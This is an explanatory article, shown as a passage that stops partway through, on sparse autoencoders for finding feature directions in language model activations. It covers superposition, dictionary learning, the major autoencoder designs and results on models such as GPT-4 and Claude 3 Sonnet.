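# Sparse autoencoders: finding feature directions in language model activations, and whether they capture relations

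## What is a feature direction, and why is it hard to find?

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that researchers use to study a larger one. They train it on the lists of numbers that a language model computes while processing text, and it learns to rewrite each list as a sum of a few fixed patterns from a stock of thousands or millions. People can name many of the patterns, such as one that appears in legal text and another that appears in flattery. The method is part of mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to work out how a trained network computes its output. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) dates the method's use on small language models to late 2023 and on large commercial ones, Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet and OpenAI's GPT-4, to 2024.

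A set of features resembles a vocabulary, but it is less clear whether it also contains anything like a grammar. "The dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" use the same words, so a network must also represent who bit whom to answer questions about them. Wattenberg and Viégas (2024) argued in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* that finding features is only a partial success until researchers understand how networks combine them into relations like these. Their argument starts from a specific account of how a network stores a feature.

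### Inside a language model

A language model processes text as tokens, each of which is a word or part of a word. It looks up a vector, which is a list of numbers, for each token. It revises these vectors through a series of layers and uses the final ones to compute which token is likely to come next. The vector for one token at one layer is called an activation vector. A vector of two numbers can be drawn as an arrow on a sheet of paper, with a length and a direction. An activation vector also has a length and a direction, but in a space with many more dimensions, often thousands.

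In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, each layer adds its output to the vector it receives instead of replacing it. The running total for each token is called the residual stream. Researchers often treat it as a communication channel through which earlier layers pass information to later ones.

Part of each layer consists of neurons. In the simplest design, a neuron takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the vector and applies a function such as ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the others unchanged. The result, a single number, is the neuron's activation. The neuron then multiplies one fixed vector by its activation and adds the product to the residual stream (Shone and Dunlap, 2026, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*).

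### The linear representation hypothesis

A feature is a property of the input, or of the model's own processing, that the network represents. The linear representation hypothesis is a claim about the form this takes. In the version that work on sparse autoencoders commonly assumes, which Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, write down, an activation vector is a weighted sum:

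x = b + a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₘvₘ

Here x is the activation vector and b is a baseline that is the same for every input. Each v is a feature direction, a vector of length 1 that represents one feature, such as "this text is in French". Its coefficient a is the strength of that feature on this token, which is zero when the feature is absent and never negative. The network can represent m features at this layer. For any one token, most of the coefficients are zero, because most features are irrelevant to any particular text, such as a sentence about French cooking. Under the hypothesis, each feature has one direction, although some features appear to need several.

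Early support for the hypothesis came from word vectors. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) describes the best-known case. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the one for "woman" gives a vector near the one for "queen", as if one direction stood for gender and another for royalty. The paper also makes clear that "linear" describes only how a network represents a feature. The hypothesis allows many layers of nonlinear computation to detect that a remark is sarcastic, as long as the network then records the result by adding a vector to its activations. This format is convenient because a neuron in the next layer starts by taking a weighted sum of its inputs and can therefore pick out a direction in one step.

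That weighted sum is an inner product. To take the inner product of two vectors, multiply their matching entries and add up the results. For two arrows of length 1 it is 1 if they coincide, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. To read the first coefficient, subtract the baseline and take the inner product with v₁:

⟨x − b, v₁⟩ = a₁ + a₂⟨v₂, v₁⟩ + a₃⟨v₃, v₁⟩ + …

If all the directions are perpendicular, every term after the first is zero and the readout equals a₁. If they are not, other active features also contribute to the readout, which researchers call interference.

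The best direction for reading a feature from an activation vector can differ from the direction the network uses to write it. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) distinguishes the claim that activations are weighted sums of directions from the claim that an inner product can recover each weight. Earlier work often treated the two as one claim. Suppose "cat" has the direction (1, 0) and "happy" the direction (0.6, 0.8). When both are active at strength 1, the activation vector is (1.6, 0.8), and its inner product with the cat direction is 1.6, which is too high. An inner product with (1, −0.75) gives exactly 1, because that direction is perpendicular to "happy". This correction works as long as the features do not outnumber the dimensions.

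### Neurons and superposition

Finding feature directions would be easy if each feature had its own neuron, because we could note what makes each neuron fire. This sometimes works in image models, where Elhage and colleagues mention neurons that reliably detect curves, but they found such neurons rare in language models. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. Shu and colleagues cite one that fires on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. As a rough indication of scale, the post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* reports that GPT-4's short explanations captured more than half of the variation in activity for only 5,203 of the 307,000 neurons in GPT-2, a small early model. That figure depends on GPT-4's skill at explaining as well as on the neurons. The most famous polysemantic neuron is in an image model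 and responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, however, Cammarata now argues that the field misread this evidence and that most neurons are interpretable.

The individual coordinates of the residual stream are even less useful for finding features, because they have no special standing. Elhage and colleagues point out that if you apply any invertible linear transformation to the vectors and undo it in the weights that read them, the model computes the same outputs, but every coordinate now means something different.

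Polysemantic neurons can arise in more than one way. *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022) notes that the feature directions might be rotated relative to the neurons. For example, if two neurons correspond to north and east on a map, and two features point north-east and north-west, the north neuron fires for both features. This happens even though there are no more features than neurons and the features are perpendicular. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees would line each one up with a single feature.

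After 2022, most of the field adopted superposition as the explanation. In superposition, a network stores more features than it has dimensions, so the feature directions cannot all be perpendicular and no rotation can line them all up with neurons. *Representational Capacity* (2026) points out that using one coordinate per concept would limit the number of concepts to the width of the vector. Superposition avoids this limit because, although an n-dimensional space has room for only n perpendicular directions, the number of *nearly* perpendicular directions grows exponentially with n.

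Elhage and colleagues showed that training can produce superposition in very small networks. They generated artificial inputs in which each entry stood for one feature and was zero with a fixed probability, and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. They trained a network to compress these inputs into fewer dimensions and then reconstruct them, with a ReLU at the output. Errors on more important features were weighted more heavily. In one experiment, the network had two dimensions for five features. When the features were always active, the network gave perpendicular directions to the two most important and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it represented four features, using two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it represented all five, with their directions arranged as a pentagon. A version without the ReLU never benefited from storing more features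 than it had dimensions. The results show that rarer features encourage superposition, but Elhage and colleagues said it was very unclear how much carries over to real networks.

### Three directions in a plane

The smallest interesting case shows both why superposition works and where it breaks down. For three equally important and equally rare features in two dimensions, the best arrangement is an equilateral triangle, so take three arrows of length 1 at 120 degrees to one another:

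v₁ = (1, 0), v₂ = (−1/2, √3/2), v₃ = (−1/2, −√3/2)

The inner product of any two of them is −1/2, and the three add up to zero. Let the baseline b be zero.

Suppose only the first feature is active, at strength 1. Then x = v₁, and its inner products with the three directions are 1, −1/2 and −1/2. The two negative numbers are interference. Since coefficients are never negative, we can set these two to zero, as a ReLU does, which leaves the correct coefficients 1, 0, 0. Multiplying each direction by its coefficient and adding the results gives back x.

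Suppose the first and second features are both active at strength 1. The vector is x = v₁ + v₂, which equals −v₃. The first feature contributes 1 to the readout for v₁ and the second contributes −1/2, so the readout is 1/2. The readout for v₂ is also 1/2, and the one for v₃ is −1. Setting the negative readout to zero leaves 1/2, 1/2 and 0. The correct features are active, but at half their true strength, so the rebuilt vector ½v₁ + ½v₂ is half as long as the original. If all three features are active at strength 1, the vectors cancel and x is zero, just as it is when no feature is active.

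How much this matters depends on how often features are active together. If each of the three is active 5% of the time, independently of the others, then about 95% of the cases with any active feature have only one, and the simple readout gets those exactly right. If each is active half the time, the share falls to 43%. Sparsity, meaning that few features are active at once, makes recovery possible.

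When two features are active, the vector still contains the information needed to identify them, but the inner products don't extract it. The correct coefficients are 1, 1, 0, and every other non-negative combination that gives −v₃ adds the same amount to all three. A procedure that searches for the combination with the smallest total strength therefore returns the correct answer. Garg and colleagues studied how many more dimensions a layer needs without such a search. To store m features, of which at most k are active at once, a layer needs a number of dimensions proportional to k log(m/k) if any decoding procedure is allowed. For inner products alone, k² log m dimensions suffice, and Garg and colleagues proved that one cannot do much better, even with a cut-off such as ReLU added. Squaring the number of stored features therefore only doubles the number of dimensions that the inner-product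 scheme needs, while doubling the number active at once roughly quadruples it.

### Dictionary learning

The triangle example took the directions as known. For a real model, nobody knows the directions, their number or the coefficients, and we can only collect many activation vectors. Sparsity also helps us find the directions. Suppose the three features in the example are rarely active and vary in strength. If we plot a few thousand of the resulting vectors as points in the plane, nearly all the non-zero points fall on three rays from the centre, and these rays are the feature directions. If the features are each active half the time, more than half of the non-zero points fall between the rays, which makes the rays harder to see.

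Dictionary learning means finding both the directions and the coefficients from the data alone, and the set of learned directions is called the dictionary. This problem has no unique solution without further assumptions, so dictionary learning favors solutions in which most coefficients are zero.

The idea reached its classic form in 1996, in Olshausen and Field's *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*. Cells in the first visual area of the mammalian cortex respond to edges at a particular place, angle and scale, and Olshausen and Field wanted to know whether the statistics of natural scenes could account for this. They treated each small image patch as a sum of patterns, each multiplied by a coefficient, and looked for patterns that minimised an objective with two terms. The first term was the squared error between the patch and its reconstruction.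 The second was a penalty that was larger when activity was spread over more coefficients. With the penalty log(1 + a²), for example, a single coefficient of 1 adds 0.69, while two coefficients of 0.71, which have the same sum of squares, add 0.81. The procedure alternated between finding the best coefficients for the current patterns and adjusting the patterns slightly to lower the average objective over many patches.

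Olshausen and Field first tried this on artificial images built from known patterns, and it recovered them, including ones that overlapped. They then trained 192 patterns on patches of 16 by 16 pixels from ten photographs of the American northwest. The great majority of the learned patterns were short, oriented edges at a definite position and scale, much like the patterns the brain cells respond to. Principal components analysis, the standard method for finding perpendicular directions of greatest variance, had not produced localised patterns of this kind. The artificial images were the stricter test because the right answer was known. The results from natural images could be compared with independent evidence from the cortex, but there is no obvious equivalent for checking features found in a language model.

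Those 192 patterns were also fewer than the 256 pixels in a patch. Superposition calls for an overcomplete dictionary, one with more entries than the data have dimensions. Olshausen and Field (1997) studied that case in *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set*.

### Features, latents and concepts

A dictionary contains whatever directions lower the training loss, and the model may not use them. Bolik and colleagues therefore reserve "feature" for what the model itself operates on and "latent" for a learned direction that may or may not encode a feature. Much of the literature uses "feature" for both. For example, in the plane of the triangle, a latent pointing midway between v₁ and v₂ would match neither feature. It would respond at strength 1/2 to either feature alone and at full strength to the pair.

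Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions of a feature and committed to none. The first counts any function of the input, which would include an arbitrary mixture of "cat" and "car". The second counts only properties that people understand, which would exclude anything a network has discovered that people don't yet understand. Their example is a chemical structure that the protein-folding system AlphaFold might rely on before any chemist had recognised it. The third, which they leaned towards, counts any property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron, though they conceded that this is slightly circular.

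Wattenberg and Viégas prefer to think of a feature as a unit of data that is useful for later computation. On that view, some features describe the input, while others hold intermediate results or prepare the output. People usually name a latent by reading the passages on which it fires, which favours features of the input. A latent that tracks what the model is about to write can easily be labelled as describing the text the model has just read.

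## How does a sparse autoencoder learn its directions?

Olshausen and Field's procedure searched for the best coefficients separately for each image patch, which would be slow for billions of activation vectors. A sparse autoencoder replaces the search with an encoder that turns an activation vector into a list of latent activations in a single step. Its decoder then turns the list back into a vector. Training adjusts both the encoder and decoder until the output is close to the input and few latents are active.

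### Encoding, decoding and the loss

Researchers first choose a site in the language model, such as the residual stream after a certain layer. They run the model over a large body of text and record the activation vector for each token. The language model's weights stay fixed throughout. Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, used a billion tokens of web text for each dictionary and took the vectors from layer 8 of GPT-2 Small, whose activation vectors have 768 dimensions. Their dictionaries for this model had between 3,072 and 24,576 latents, or 4 to 32 times the number of dimensions.

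The vectors go into the sparse autoencoder in batches of a few thousand or more. For each vector x, the encoder computes

z = σ(W_e(x − b_d) + b_e)

Here b_d is a learned baseline, corresponding to b in the linear representation hypothesis. The matrix W_e has one row for each latent. The encoder takes the inner product of each row with x − b_d, adds that latent's entry in the learned offset b_e, and applies σ, which is ReLU in the basic design. The result, z, is the list of latent activations.

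The decoder computes the reconstruction

x̂ = W_d z + b_d = b_d + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

where d₁ to dₘ are the columns of W_d. This sum has the same form as the one in the linear representation hypothesis, with each column in the place of a feature direction. Researchers therefore treat the decoder columns as the candidate feature directions.

The encoder rows are used to read features, not write them. In the earlier example, with "cat" at (1, 0) and "happy" at (0.6, 0.8), the decoder columns would be those two directions, but a good encoder would have the rows (1, −0.75) and (0, 1.25), neither of which points along its feature.

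To train the network we need a number that measures how badly it is doing. The basic loss, which Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, take as their baseline, is

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₘ)

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the L1 penalty, which is the sum of the activations multiplied by a constant λ that the researcher chooses. A larger λ gives fewer active latents and a worse reconstruction. Researchers really want to keep L0, the number of active latents, low. But L0 is hard to train on because it stays the same under almost any tiny change to the weights, so it can't be used to work out which way to adjust them. They use the L1 penalty instead because it changes smoothly.

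After each batch, the training program calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the average loss, then adjusts all the weights slightly to lower it. Nobody supplies labels for the features during training.

### Why the columns have a fixed length

Training could shrink the L1 penalty towards zero without switching off any latents, by lengthening the decoder directions and scaling down the activations to match. Suppose we make d₁ ten times longer and scale down the encoder so that z₁ is always a tenth of what it was. The product z₁d₁ is unchanged, and so is the reconstruction, but the penalty on z₁ falls to a tenth. The same rescaling works for every latent and by any factor.

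The usual remedy is to hold every decoder column at length 1. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) does this by rescaling the columns after every update. Another option is to let the lengths vary and multiply each activation by the length of its column before adding up the penalty. Shrinking an activation and lengthening its column to compensate then doesn't lower the penalty, because their product stays the same. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) describes a method of this kind, which ends by rescaling every column to length 1 and adjusting the encoder so that the reconstructions stay the same.

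Unit length also makes activations easier to compare, because z₁ is then the length of the vector that the latent contributes. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) warn that setting a latent to 1 may not be an equal intervention in two dictionaries that treat column lengths differently.

### Shrinkage

Even with the loophole closed, the L1 penalty distorts the activations. Consider a single latent whose direction is exactly right, and an activation vector that contains only this feature, at strength a. The loss is

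(a − z)² + λz

Its slope with respect to z is −2(a − z) + λ, which is zero when

z = a − λ/2

With a = 1 and λ = 0.2, the loss is lowest at z = 0.9, where it is 0.01 + 0.18 = 0.19. The correct activation, z = 1, has a loss of 0.20. Researchers call this underestimate shrinkage. The penalty lowers every active latent by the same amount, so weak features lose a larger share of their strength. A feature of strength 0.2 gets an activation of 0.1, and one of strength 0.1 or less gets an activation of 0.

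Gao and colleagues checked trained dictionaries for shrinkage by keeping each token's set of active latents fixed and searching for the activations that gave the best reconstruction. For ReLU dictionaries, these activations were on average higher than the encoder's, as the derivation predicts.

### Gated and JumpReLU: separating presence from strength

The encoder's output indicates whether a feature is present and how strong it is, but sparsity depends only on whether it is present. In 2024 Rajamanoharan and two overlapping groups of colleagues, mostly at Google DeepMind, published two designs that separate detecting a feature from estimating its strength.

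The Gated design computes two weighted sums, p and q, for each latent. The activation is ReLU(q) if p is positive and zero otherwise. Both sums use the same direction in the activation vector, but each has its own scale and offset, so the design needs only two extra numbers per latent. The L1 penalty applies to the positive part of p and not to q, so training can set q to the right strength.

The on-off decision has no slope, so the reconstruction error cannot train p. Rajamanoharan and colleagues therefore added a third term to the loss, the error of a second reconstruction that uses the positive part of p as the activations. This reconstruction uses a frozen copy of the decoder so that it cannot alter the dictionary. Results got worse when they unfroze the copy. The extra pass increases the computation for each training step by 50%, but total training time usually rises by much less because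 running the language model and loading its activations take up much of that time.

Gated dictionaries showed essentially no shrinkage and needed about half as many active latents as the baseline for a comparable reconstruction. Rajamanoharan and colleagues tested whether scaling up a baseline dictionary's activations after training would give the same benefit. Using a one-layer model, they froze the baseline's directions and learned a new scale and offset for each latent. This removed the shrinkage but closed only a small part of the gap between the baseline and Gated dictionaries, which suggests that the L1 penalty had also made the baseline learn worse directions.

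JumpReLU gets a similar separation from a single weighted sum. Each latent has its own learned threshold θ, and its activation is the weighted sum if that exceeds θ and zero otherwise. Suppose that a latent's weighted sum is 1 when its feature is present, and that interference can raise the sum to as much as 0.3 when the feature is absent. ReLU keeps these false activations. Lowering the offset by 0.3 removes them, but also reduces the true activation to 0.7. A threshold of 0.3 removes them and leaves the true activation at 1.

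Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, trained this design with a penalty of λ for each active latent, whatever its strength. In the one-latent case, switching the latent on at the correct strength removes an error of a² and adds a penalty of λ, so the best z is a when a² exceeds λ and zero otherwise. With λ = 0.2, features weaker than about 0.45 disappear and stronger ones keep their full strength.

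This penalty is the count that seemed impossible to train on, but training becomes possible by considering its average over many tokens. For one token, a tiny rise in the threshold almost never changes anything, but across a large dataset it always removes a few activations that were just above the old value. Each removal lowers the penalty by λ but loses whatever the activation contributed to the reconstruction. *Jumping Ahead* estimates this trade-off from the readings that fall inside a narrow window around the threshold, using a technique called a straight-through estimator. The estimate is noisy if the window is too narrow and biased if it is too wide.

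λ controls the number of active latents only indirectly, so someone starting on a new model has to train several dictionaries to find the right value. To get JumpReLU dictionaries with roughly 16, 32 and 64 active latents, Bussmann, Leask and Nanda needed penalties of 0.004, 0.0018 and 0.0008 on GPT-2 Small, but 0.02, 0.005 and 0.001 on Google's Gemma 2 2B. JumpReLU also produced more latents that fire on over 10% of tokens than the Gated design did. These latents tend to be harder to interpret, but they made up less than 0.06% of a dictionary of 131,000.

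### TopK and BatchTopK: setting the number directly

Gao and colleagues avoided the tuning by setting the number of active features directly in the encoder. TopK keeps the k largest activations for each token and sets the rest to zero. The loss then needs no sparsity penalty, which removes the cause of shrinkage. When they repeated their search for better activations on TopK dictionaries, the search no longer pushed the activations upwards. Fixing the column length also becomes optional, though it still improved reconstruction slightly.

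The drawback is that every token gets exactly k latents, however much or little the model represents there. Gao and colleagues thought this was probably not ideal and would have preferred to fix the average number per token. TopK dictionaries can also become so tuned to the k used in training that keeping many more latents later makes the reconstruction worse instead of better. Adding a second reconstruction term during training, with four times as many latents and an eighth of the weight, fixed this but slightly reduced accuracy at the original k.

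BatchTopK fixes the average number of active latents per token at k. In a batch of n tokens, it keeps the n × k largest activations wherever they occur, so some tokens get more than k and others fewer. The table shows how each rule changes the same readings, for two tokens and a dictionary of four latents.

| Rule | Token A, readings 2.0, 1.5, 0.9, 0.1 | Token B, readings 0.7, 0.2, 0.1, −0.4 |
|---|---|---|
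| ReLU | 2.0, 1.5, 0.9, 0.1 | 0.7, 0.2, 0.1, 0 |
| JumpReLU, all thresholds 0.5 | 2.0, 1.5, 0.9, 0 | 0.7, 0, 0, 0 |
| TopK, k = 2 | 2.0, 1.5, 0, 0 | 0.7, 0.2, 0, 0 |
| BatchTopK, k = 2, both tokens in one batch | 2.0, 1.5, 0.9, 0 | 0.7, 0, 0, 0 |

TopK drops a reading of 0.9 from the first token and keeps one of 0.2 from the second, while BatchTopK keeps the 0.9 and drops the 0.2. In a real dictionary, Bussmann and colleagues found that BatchTopK used a single latent on some tokens and more than 80 on others. Many of the tokens with very few latents were the marker that opens every text, which comes before any content.

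Because BatchTopK shares a budget across the batch, a token's latents depend on which other tokens are in it. That would be awkward for anyone studying a single sentence, so after training, one threshold for all latents replaces the shared budget. Bussmann and colleagues set it to the smallest activation kept in a batch, averaged over many batches. The finished dictionary is then a JumpReLU dictionary with a shared threshold, which is why the two rows in the table agree. At the same average number of active latents, BatchTopK reconstructed activations better than TopK on both models they tested. On Gemma 2 2B, its reconstructions were also closer than JumpReLU's, but substituting them into the model usually worsened its predictions more.

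### Matryoshka: keeping the general latents

The designs so far all aim at a better reconstruction from a given number of latents. But a dictionary can use fewer latents in ways unrelated to how the model stores its features. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem.

Suppose a model represents both "punctuation mark" and "comma". A faithful dictionary would use two latents on every comma, but a single comma latent can replace them if its direction includes the punctuation direction. A larger dictionary has room for more of these narrow latents, and the general punctuation latent may then fail to activate on some punctuation marks or disappear entirely. Features that often occur together can also be merged into one latent. If "red" and "triangle" have perpendicular directions and are both active at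 strength 1, two separate latents have a total activation of 2. A single "red triangle" latent pointing midway between them needs an activation of only 1.41, so merging them lowers even the L1 penalty.

A Matryoshka dictionary, which takes its name from the Russian nesting dolls, puts the latents in a fixed order and requires several reconstructions at once. With sizes of, say, 1,000, 4,000 and 16,000, the first 1,000 latents have to reconstruct the activation vector as well as they can alone, then the first 4,000, then all of them. The loss adds up the errors:

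L = ‖x − x̂₁‖² + ‖x − x̂₂‖² + ‖x − x̂₃‖²

If the comma latent is number 9,000, the first two reconstructions don't use it, so a punctuation latent among the first 1,000 has to fire on commas as well. The nesting changes only the loss, so it works with any rule for choosing active latents. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues combined it with BatchTopK for Gemma 2 2B.

The benefits of nesting come with slightly worse reconstruction and a modest increase in training time. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that nesting also does not guarantee the same useful latents from one training run to the next.

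### Dead latents

In a large dictionary, many latents stop firing during training and never start again. Gao and colleagues counted a latent as dead if it had not fired for 10 million tokens. Without countermeasures, up to 90% of the latents in their test dictionaries died. Anthropic had earlier trained a dictionary of 34 million latents, but only 12 million were alive.

Training changes a latent's weights only when the latent fires, because when its activation is zero, a small change to those weights has no effect on the reconstruction. A latent that fires on no token therefore stays that way, and is called dead. Dead latents still take up memory and computation, and they make the dictionary effectively smaller than its nominal size.

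An early remedy was to pause training at intervals and give the dead latents new starting weights. Gao and colleagues instead added an auxiliary loss that trains dead latents to reconstruct the error left by the live ones, x − x̂. It uses the dead latents with the highest readings, typically 512 of them. This term has a small weight, usually 1/32, and adds about 10% to the computation. They also started each encoder row parallel to its decoder column, so that every latent initially responds to the same direction it adds to the reconstruction. With both measures, only 7% of the latents were dead in their largest dictionary, which had 16 million.

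Anthropic's 2025 recipe adds a small penalty for every latent whose reading is below its threshold, which nudges silent latents back towards firing. It also sets the starting offsets so that about 10,000 latents fire on each activation vector at first, then raises the sparsity penalty gradually from zero throughout training.

Dead latents still occur despite the auxiliary loss. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), which tests dictionaries on artificial data, found that their number rose when BatchTopK dictionaries had only about 15 active latents per token, and rose more in the Matryoshka version. Most of these latents fired occasionally, but too rarely to count as alive. Adapting the auxiliary loss to the Matryoshka version's nested structure reduced the number of dead latents.

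### Choosing the site, the size and the data

Someone training a dictionary has to make several choices that the loss does not determine. The first is which activations to use. They can come from the residual stream or from a single component that adds to it, such as the neurons of one layer or its attention, the mechanism that moves information between tokens. Gao and colleagues used the residual stream five-sixths of the way through GPT-4. They wanted a layer late enough to contain many features, but not so late that it was specialised for predicting the next token.

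The scale of the inputs affects which directions a sparse autoencoder learns. Because the loss squares the errors, a direction that is 100 times larger than another counts 10,000 times as much. *Readout Scaling Shapes Sparse Feature Recovery* (Xiao and Wilson, 2026) generated data from known directions and then stretched them unevenly, by up to a factor of 100, as a model's last step can when it converts activations into scores for each possible output. A dictionary trained on the stretched data matched the true directions with an average similarity of 0.506, where 1 is perfect. Undoing the stretch before training raised this to 0.913. But when the data had been sparse in the stretched space originally, undoing the stretch made the match worse, and nobody knows which case applies to a real language model.

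Reconstruction error is a poor guide to how wide the dictionary should be, because it generally falls as the dictionary grows. Gao and colleagues give the extreme case of a dictionary with a latent for every possible activation vector, which would reconstruct everything perfectly with one active latent and explain nothing. In practice, computation limits the width, because the encoder has to compute a value for every latent, even though the decoder only processes the active ones. Wider dictionaries also need more data. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the number of tokens needed for training to level off grew roughly as the number of latents to the power 0.6 for GPT-2 Small and 0.65 for GPT-4, so ten times as many latents needed four to four and a half times as many tokens. They trained the 16-million-latent dictionary on 40 billion tokens and had to stop before it levelled off.

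A sparse autoencoder usually has between 20 and 200 active latents per token. With too few, it cannot reproduce the activation vector, and with a number close to the vector's dimension, reconstruction becomes trivial. Researchers have no principled way to pick a value, so they tend to train autoencoders with a range of values. For the 2025 version of their benchmark, *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) trained seven designs at three widths and six levels of sparsity on two models. They had concluded from their first round that the best configuration depends on the task, although large Matryoshka dictionaries later did well on most of their tests.

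The training text also matters, because a feature that rarely appears in it contributes little to the average loss, so the dictionary may not learn a latent for it. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe methods that sample specialised text more heavily to capture rare concepts. Passage length can matter too. Gao and colleagues used passages of 64 tokens, which they suspected were too short to show GPT-4's most interesting behaviour.

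### The designs in current use

No single design has replaced the others. Anthropic's January 2025 recipe uses JumpReLU with a penalty that rises steeply for weak activations and then levels off, so it behaves much like a count of active features. *The Knowledge Microscope* (2025), a study of how models store facts, also used JumpReLU. *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders* (2025) combined Matryoshka nesting with BatchTopK to study a model that reads medical scans.

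The simpler rules remain common in 2026. Xiao and Wilson used TopK with decoder columns of length 1. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) gives each concept several directions instead of one, but keeps a fixed number of active units and an auxiliary loss for dead ones. The November survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes BatchTopK as Bussmann, Leask and Nanda defined it two years earlier. Newer proposals mostly change how active latents are allocated. For example, AdaptiveK, which Lamsiyah and colleagues include in their survey, estimates each input's complexity and sets the number of active latents accordingly.

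## What have sparse autoencoders found in language models?

In autumn 2023, two papers reported that dictionaries for small language models contained many latents that people could name. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) studied two models from the open Pythia family, and *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) studied a one-layer transformer. It was unclear whether the method would work on a commercial model without costing too much. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) then applied it to Claude 3 Sonnet, and Gao and colleagues applied it to GPT-4. Newer models have long since replaced both, but the method's best-known examples still come from these four papers.

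| Paper | Model and site | Number of latents | Design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cunningham and colleagues | Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, mainly the residual stream | Twice the number of dimensions in the main comparison | ReLU with L1 penalty |
| Bricken and colleagues | One-layer transformer, its 512 neurons | 512 to 131,072, mostly 4,096 | ReLU with L1 penalty |
| Templeton and colleagues | Claude 3 Sonnet, residual stream at the middle layer | 1 million, 4 million and 34 million | ReLU with L1 penalty |
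| Gao and colleagues | GPT-4, residual stream five-sixths of the way through | Up to 16 million | TopK |

### Small models, 2023

Cunningham and colleagues used language models to judge many latents without reading examples for each. They showed GPT-4 passages on which a latent fires and asked it to describe the latent. A language model then used the description to predict how strongly the latent would fire on other passages. The latent's score is the correlation between predicted and actual activations. Scores varied a lot within one dictionary. Among its first five latents, one for the letter W scored 0.55 and one for legal terms scored 0.19, while one that GPT-4 described as "actions performed by a subject or object" scored −0.11.

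In the early layers, latents scored far better on average than single coordinates, random directions, principal components or directions from independent component analysis. This advantage shrank with depth: by layer 4 independent component analysis did about as well, and in the final layer the latents scored only slightly higher. Cunningham and colleagues thought the scoring might be part of the reason, because late latents are often best explained by their effect on the output, which GPT-4 wasn't shown.

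They also checked whether the latents affect what the model does. In one test sentence, Alice and Bob go to a store and Alice gives a snack to someone, so the model should continue with "Bob". They ran the model on this sentence and on a version with "Vanessa" in place of "Bob", then copied latent activations from the second run into the first. Copying a few latents brought the predictions closer to those for the Vanessa version than copying the same number of principal components did.

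Bricken and colleagues trusted human judgement more than any automatic score. One of them rated latents and neurons without knowing which was which, using examples from the whole range of activation strengths. The range matters because a polysemantic neuron can look consistent if you see only its strongest examples. On a scale where anything above 8 counted as quite interpretable, the median score was 12 for latents and 0 for neurons. A score of 0 meant the rater could not even guess what the neuron represented. The gap is large, but it comes from a single rater and 162 latents and neurons.

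Researchers estimated how much of the layer the dictionary captured by replacing the neurons' activations with the dictionary's reconstruction of them. The model kept 79% of the improvement in prediction that the neurons provide, and 94.5% with the largest dictionary.

### Commercial models, 2024

The sparse autoencoders trained on Claude 3 Sonnet used fewer than 300 active latents per token on average and accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations. Templeton and colleagues checked that the latents weren't copies of neurons. For 82% of a random sample of latents, no neuron in any earlier layer had a correlation above 0.3 with the latent.

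Even the largest dictionary was incomplete. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, but Templeton and colleagues found latents for only about 60% of them. Whether a concept had its own latent depended mostly on how often the concept appeared in the training text. With 12 million live latents, a concept needed roughly one mention in 12 million tokens to have an even chance of getting its own latent. By the same rule, a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary of about a billion live latents. A concept without its own latent can still be represented in the reconstruction by a combination of others. Templeton and colleagues point out that one latent for large cities that aren't capitals and another for places in New York state would together identify New York City.

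Gao and colleagues measured how reconstruction improves with scale. When they used the best dictionary for each amount of computation, the error fell approximately as a power of that amount, so each doubling reduced it by a similar proportion. Larger language models needed more latents to reach the same error. For GPT-4, they also fitted a formula that predicts the error from the number of latents and the number active at once. With 128 active latents, the formula implies that going from 1 million to 16 million latents lowers the unexplained variance from about 28% to 23%. It also implies that no increase in dictionary size would bring the unexplained variance below about 18%. One possible explanation they give is that part of the activation vector is unstructured noise.

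They also replaced GPT-4's activation vectors with the reconstructions from the 16-million-latent dictionary. The resulting model predicted text only as well as one trained with 10% of GPT-4's computation, even though the dictionary recovered 98.2% of the model's performance by the measure that Bricken and colleagues had used. That measure compares the damage from the replacement with the damage from setting the whole residual stream to zero, which is so destructive that even a poor reconstruction scores high.

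### The kinds of latents

Some latents respond to a single token. Bricken and colleagues found many of these in their smallest dictionaries, including one for the token "P" at the start of a word. These latents were puzzling because the model can predict what usually follows a given token without using its neurons. In larger dictionaries, the "P" latent split into many latents that fire on "P" in different contexts. This is an example of feature splitting, in which several narrower latents replace a broader one as the dictionary grows.

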